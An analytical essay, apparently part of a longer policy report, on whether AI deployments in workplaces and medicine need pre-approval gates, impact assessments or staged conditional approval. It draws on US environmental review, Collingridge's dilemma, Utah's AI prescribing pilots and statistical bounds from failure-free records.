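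If assessments mainly work by changing what firms propose, inaccurate forecasts are a reason to require assessments without letting them stop projects. The main counterargument is that firms may not change their proposals unless a project can be refused.

US environmental law provides some evidence of how forecasts affect decisions without a gate, because an agency can approve a project however bad its predicted effects are. By the end of 1973, federal agencies had written almost 5,000 impact statements. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1974), the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and other public works, credited the law with making it drop 24 projects, delay 44 and significantly modify 197. The Corps reported these figures itself, and there is no total number of projects to compare them with. Courts were also sending back inadequate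 statements, so agencies faced a threat, though not a direct veto. The same review describes court cases in which the agency seemed to have decided first and written the analysis afterwards to justify the decision.

*Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, suggests two ways environmental review can change projects without a veto. Agencies may make a project less damaging to avoid the burden of a full review, as the legal scholar Brad Karkkainen has noted. They also have to hire people who can do the analysis, such as fisheries scientists in an agency of dam builders, and the new staff may bring different priorities. The post cites Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, as evidence of this change in agency culture. But agencies may also avoid useful work, such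 as managing forests to reduce fire risk, because it might require a review.

The support firm might decide not to record which worker took over each chat, to avoid a privacy assessment. Leaving out that record is easy while the firm is designing the system and hard once managers rely on the rankings. An article in Environmental Law Reporter likewise argues that assessment has most influence before an agency has committed money and prestige. But the firm might also give up an agent that would have helped its staff.

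Matthew Cashmore's *The role of science in environmental impact assessment* (2004) identifies two main views of assessment, as applied science and as civic science. Poor predictions are a serious failure under the applied view. Under the civic view, an assessment is valuable largely because it helps people take part in the decision, so it can succeed even when some predictions are wrong. Most arguments for a gate that doesn't rely on accuracy are closer to the civic view.

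One argument for a gate is that it gives workers time to bargain, as German works councils' veto over monitoring technology does. Nobody seems to have measured how much workers gain from the extra time.

Disclosure is another benefit. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, separates two aims of assessing algorithms: making firms reduce harm early and creating records that help regulators write better policy later. Selbst expects the profit motive and fear of liability to undermine early mitigation, since only the firm has the necessary information. The records can still be useful if firms comply only partly.

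Publicity can also make companies improve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case in which researchers tested commercial face-analysis software and published the results. A year later, the named companies had substantially reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, while a company the researchers had not named had not. This supports publishing outsiders' test results more than publishing a firm's own forecast.

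### Four objections

Assessments can turn into box-ticking. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites studies showing that an audit of hiring software can satisfy New York City's law without fully assessing bias. Public registers of algorithms face similar criticism. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a study of German registers, notes that the organisation using the system usually writes the entry and nobody has to verify it, which critics call "ethics theater". But it also reports that registers tend to be better at prompting reflection and learning inside an organisation than at helping the public hold it to account.

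An assessment can also be too long to serve its purpose. Bond, Retief and colleagues (2024), in *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch*, note that US impact statements average 700 pages, although the usual limit is 150. They add that decision makers who already have a view tend to pick the evidence that supports it. In their judgment, no one has shown in more than 50 years that environmental assessment is worth its cost. They would shorten the assessments, rely more on legal limits on harm, and charge developers for the damage they cause whether or not an assessment is required. Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, similarly concluded that assessments play a limited role in decisions about consent and design, mainly because they are poorly integrated with those decisions.

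The paperwork for workplace AI could itself be harmful. *Accountability Capture* (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about keeping records to make algorithms accountable, and found that some employees resisted the record-keeping, which raised concerns about surveillance and privacy. An employer that logs every action of an AI agent to satisfy a regulator will also log much of what its staff do.

Applicants often write their own forecasts. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a 23-question form that US local governments ask AI suppliers to fill in. Of 39 completed forms, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. Suppliers often treated the form as marketing, and the coalition of governments behind it mainly checked that the answers were complete. However, the forms are voluntary and often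 public, so suppliers have reason to withhold information they might give a regulator in confidence. Governments also found the forms useful for starting conversations in which they could ask better questions.

A regulator can reduce this problem by controlling who writes or checks the forecast. In the early 1970s the US Federal Power Commission let licence applicants do the early stages of the environmental analysis, until a court rejected the practice. NICE takes a milder approach, in which manufacturers supply the models and independent reviewers check them.

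Disclosure may also fail to reach the people affected. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared Canada's published assessment of a system that sorts visa applications by risk with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The assessment did not adequately capture the effects of waiting and uncertainty, and applicants relied on one another's experiences to guess how decisions were made. Reddit users may not be typical applicants, but a workplace assessment written without the staff could miss effects on them in the same way.

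A gate can also act as a veto by causing delay. Suppose that the 0.1 million in the example covers only paperwork, and that gains and losses build up evenly over two years and end on a fixed date. Of every 100 proposals, the regulator clears 72 harmless ones and mistakenly clears four harmful ones. Averaged over all 100, each month of delay loses 0.06 million per proposal in gains from the harmless ones and avoids about 0.02 million in losses from the harmful ones. A delay of a little over three months therefore cancels the whole value of the gate.

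People who will never accept a project can exploit the review process. Legal Planet's *NEPA as a veto point* (2025) warns that projects with such opponents may never happen or may face high legal costs. It adds that slow reviews may also help by moderating sharp swings in government policy. That benefit doesn't obviously apply to a company choosing software. A fixed deadline, after which the firm may go ahead, would limit the damage, but it would also give an understaffed regulator less time to find problems.

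Finally, a gate may favour large firms, because much of the cost of an assessment doesn't depend on the size of the deployment. If *H* and *B* shrink in proportion to the deployment while *C* stays at 0.1 million, the gate is worthwhile only for deployments at least 42% as large as the one in the example. For a deployment a tenth the size of the example, the gate loses 0.08 million per proposal. If that deployment is harmless, the assessment would cost half of its gain, compared with 5% for the full-sized one.

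Exempting small firms, as California's rules largely do, removes this disadvantage, but if 1,000 exempt firms buy the same faulty agent, the total harm can be as large as at one big employer. The supplier could instead write one assessment for all its customers, but it would have a strong interest in a favorable result and wouldn't know how each firm planned to use the agent.

### Collingridge's dilemma

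In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling any new technology. Early on, people can still change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive.

*Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI governance, suggests that the dilemma may be more apparent with AI than anywhere else, because some risks are hard to forecast until many people use a system. An assessor of workplace AI faces the same dilemma on a smaller scale. The effects of the support firm's supervising jobs are hard to forecast before the firm designs those jobs, but a warning is much harder to act on once the firm has signed the contract and moved staff to other teams.

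One reply is to improve early forecasting. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes trying to predict the different futures a technology might lead to, as an alternative to keeping regulation flexible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends field tests, data on how people use AI, and structured ways of analysing risks in advance, though it notes that the structured methods are not yet widely used for AI. Forecasting may not be enough, however, because many harms may be unforeseeable. A witness with doubts about algorithmic impact assessments told a Canadian parliamentary committee of a fear that this group of harms was quite large, in testimony published on openparliament.ca.

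Collingridge's own answer relied less on foresight. According to *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), he recommended keeping several options open, preferring technologies with low fixed costs, and making small decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct. He also thought that decision makers could learn from similar past decisions even when they knew little about the new technology. In the formula, *H* is lower when a firm can easily reverse a deployment, so a regulator has less reason to block it. The same idea supports conditional approval.

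*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the dilemma comes from human decisions and institutions, not a fixed law. For example, a firm can choose a monthly contract over a five-year one, or keep enough trained staff to run the desk without the agent.

Critics have argued that Collingridge separated technology from society too sharply. Genus and Stirling add that he didn't explain how to identify in advance whom a technology would affect, or how to give those people real influence over powerful interests. Collingridge did think that learning by trial and error required groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto. A German works council has such a veto, but a support desk's customers don't.

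Some workplace changes are also hard to reverse, however careful the firm is. Commonwealth Bank was able to keep its 45 jobs because the union challenged the decision within weeks. If the staff had left and found other work, the bank could have reopened the posts but might not have been able to rehire the same people. Before approving the support firm's agent, a regulator could ask how long the desk would take to go back to working without it and what that would cost. An inspector could check most of the answer against the supplier's contract and the staff rota.

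## Approving in stages instead of predicting everything first

A regulator can grant conditional approval in stages instead of relying on a single forecast. The Cancer Drugs Fund does this for drugs whose benefit is uncertain, and Utah now does it for AI systems that take over part of a doctor's job.

In October 2026, Utah let an AI made by Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne, the first pilot of its kind according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI treats only adults with milder acne and picks from a short list of creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that,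 a doctor reviews a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

The state's own account, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, describes somewhat different stages. At first, two doctors must approve each prescription. To move on, the AI must, across hundreds of cases, agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", the rules that should block a prescription. Doctors then review its decisions weekly, and later audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month. An auditor of the pilot would first have to find out which version binds the company.

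### What a clean record can establish

At a failure rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After *n* cases without a failure, a regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, since an AI with a higher rate would get through all *n* cases without a failure less than 5% of the time.

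| Cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost none | 5% |

The first 100 patients would almost certainly reveal an AI that makes a dangerous choice for one patient in ten, but there is more than a one-in-three chance that they would miss one that does so for one patient in 100. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for heart drugs.

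These limits hold only if reviewers notice every failure. If they miss half, the limit after 100 cases doubles to 6%. The limits also apply only to cases like the ones already seen, which was a problem in an earlier Utah pilot. Since January 2026, an AI made by the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs, with a doctor approving every renewal in the first phase. Originally the AI could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions overall, but the state now requires 250 within each group of drugs. Under the old rule, a group that made up a fifth of requests would have had about 50 cases, enough only to put its failure rate below 6%. The new rule lowers that limit to 1.2%.

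When a system's record is mixed, as it usually is, whether it passes depends on what counts as a failure. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in Doctronic's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, who considered the referral appropriate 69% of the time and overcautious otherwise. Doctors therefore agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases. A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. Of these three agreement rates, only the 97% would meet the 95% standard for the acne pilot.

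A 95% standard could fail an AI that is as good as a doctor. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that Utah state officials prepared for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other.

### Errors on single cases and slow effects

Staged approval suits mistakes that affect only one case, come to light quickly and are easy to correct. Suppose the support firm gives its agent a tenth of its 2,000 daily chats. The agent will handle 3,000 chats in 15 days, and if reviewers find no serious mistakes in them, the rate of serious mistakes is probably below 0.1%.

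Wind farm operators can protect bats by responding to conditions as they arise instead of predicting them all in advance. Richardson and colleagues estimated an average of about four passes by common pipistrelles a night at turbines, but the busiest night at any detector had 2,173 bat passes. An operator that stops the blades in risky conditions doesn't need to know years ahead which nights those will be. The support firm could likewise take the agent off a chat when the customer becomes frustrated, though Alibaba's poor results after such takeovers suggest that the firm should test the takeovers too.

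The firm can't learn anything about lost skill from those 3,000 chats. Lost skill may take months to appear, and the firm can measure it only across its workers or teams.

Effects on hiring are just as slow to measure. Suppose the firm normally hires ten junior staff a quarter, and the agent leads managers to hire 30% fewer. If hiring varies randomly around its average, the firm would hire seven or fewer in 22% of quarters even without the agent, so one quarter's figure would be weak evidence. Over a year, it would hire 28 or fewer, instead of the usual 40, only about 3% of the time without the agent. But by then the firm would have hired 12 fewer junior staff, and hiring them later wouldn't give them the year of experience they had missed.

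Some effects don't appear on a small scale. The software company's reviewers could cope when one team had an agent but not when all ten did, so the company would have passed a first stage with no sign of trouble.

### When monitoring makes the gate unnecessary

In the previous section's example, the fairly good forecast made the gate worth 0.14 million euros per proposal. If monitoring stops each harmful deployment after a fifth of the loss, *H* falls from 10 million to 2 million, and the value of the gate becomes

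0.1 × 0.6 × 2 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = −0.34

The gate still blocks 18 harmless deployments in every 100 proposals, but it now prevents much less harm. Monitoring alone would save 8 million on each of the ten harmful deployments, or 0.8 million per proposal before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

That is the best case, because it assumes that monitoring catches every harmful deployment. The next table shows the values, in millions of euros per proposal, when monitoring misses some harmful deployments. It assumes that the forecast is equally good at flagging the ones that monitoring catches and the ones it misses.

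| Share of harmful deployments that monitoring catches | Average loss that remains (*H*) | Value of monitoring, before its cost | Value of adding the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0.80 | −0.34 |
| 75% | 4 | 0.60 | −0.22 |
| 50% | 6 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 25% | 8 | 0.20 | +0.02 |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | +0.14 |

Adding the gate is worthwhile only if monitoring catches fewer than about 29% of harmful deployments. But monitoring also costs money and sometimes stops a harmless deployment. If it costs 0.1 million per proposal and stops one in ten harmless deployments after they have delivered a fifth of their gains, monitoring must catch about half of the harmful ones to do better than the gate alone.

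The gate becomes valuable again if the firm dismisses its experienced staff before the monitoring data arrive, because *H* then stays close to 10 million. The same is true if a harm, such as lost skill, can't be seen until late. Similarly, Utah's officials are less willing to test a use of AI if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

A regulator could therefore require approval only for the steps that are hard to reverse. It could let the firm switch on the agent without an accepted forecast but forbid redundancies until the first results are in.

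### How staged approval goes wrong

Staged approval depends on someone collecting the data. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) required monthly reports on users, complaints, impact analyses and agreement rates. After the pilot began, the state and the company agreed to concentrate on safety measures and leave health and economic outcomes for later. About three months in, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits. Measuring safety first is sensible while a doctor checks everything, but if the state widens the pilot on safety data alone, it may find out too late that the benefits are small.

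A data collection plan can also leave out questions it needs to answer. Trigg, Barnish and colleagues (2023) found in *An Analysis of Uncertainties and Data Collection Agreements* that only 17 of 39 data collection agreements in the Cancer Drugs Fund covered all the key uncertainties NICE had named.

Reviewers may not be independent, and the people best placed to object may have no power. Doctronic's own doctors supplied the agreement figures, though the state has since begun an independent review. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the state had agreed to it, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it. The state declined the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that officials could change or cancel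 the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. That was a fair answer about safety, but the board only advises, so the officials who had approved the pilot also decided whether to stop it. They have since set up a working group with the board and asked it to help evaluate about 40 more proposals, which may be too many for officials to review properly at every stage.

Lighter review also finds new faults more slowly. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Suppose doctors are checking one in ten of the acne AI's prescriptions when an update makes it choose wrongly for 3% of patients. They would need to check about 100 prescriptions to be 95% sure of seeing a mistake. By then the AI would have issued about 1,000, about 30 of them wrong. Utah requires companies to report any severe harm within 24 hours,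 and a report returns the AI to full review. This is only a partial safeguard, because it depends on somebody noticing and reporting the harm.

Finally, a use can become too established to withdraw. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", and the company hopes to add drugs and adjust the AI so that it refers fewer cases to doctors. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a supplier makes large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Utah's best protection is that pilots expire. Each lasts at most 12 months, with up to two one-year extensions, and then the ordinary rule applies again. The company therefore has to win each extension, whereas the regulator would have to justify ending an open-ended permission. Still, refusing an extension will be harder once thousands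 of patients rely on the service.

### What to settle before the first chat

A staged rule for workplace agents would have to settle the points that have caused problems in these pilots. The table gives invented terms for the support firm.

| Term | Example for the support desk |
|---|---|
| Predictions | Fewer than one serious mistake per 1,000 chats, and ratings no more than 0.2 points below those of staff |
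| Measures | People outside the project check all of the agent's first 4,700 chats against a written definition of a serious mistake |
| Comparison group | A random tenth of routine chats goes to the agent and staff handle the rest |
| Stopping points | The firm widens the agent's use only if it made no more than one serious mistake in those chats |
| Slow effects | Staff take a test without the agent after six and 12 months, and the firm makes nobody redundant before the second test |
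| Who decides | Equal numbers from the employer and the staff, with an independent chair |
| What reopens approval | A new model, a new permission such as issuing refunds, or a new kind of chat |
| Expiry | Permission lapses after 12 months unless the panel renews it |

The stopping point allows one serious mistake because a stricter rule would reject too many good agents. Requiring a perfect record over 3,000 chats would stop 95% of agents that make one serious mistake in every 1,000 chats, but also 45% of agents that make one in every 5,000. Allowing one mistake over 4,700 chats still stops 95% of the worse agents but only 25% of the better ones, though it takes another eight or nine days of checking.

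The firm also needs a limit on retries. An agent that makes one serious mistake per 1,000 chats has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. Under Utah's policy, an AI that misses a benchmark cannot advance. A workplace rule could require the firm to explain what it has changed before it tries again.

The decision must belong to someone with authority over the whole deployment. Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot leaves open whether the AI is a medical device that needs federal review. An employer could have a similar problem if a regulator approved its agent but a works council had a veto over the logs.

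A new model or permission should restart the count, because the 4,700 chats are evidence only about the agent that handled them. At 200 chats a day, a full check takes about 24 days. If suppliers release a model every 11 weeks, the firm could check each one while the rest of the desk keeps using the version that already passed. The tests of staff skill can't be done separately for each model, since at least two new ones would arrive within six months. They would instead measure the effect of working alongside a series of agents, which is probably what the staff and the firm most need to know.
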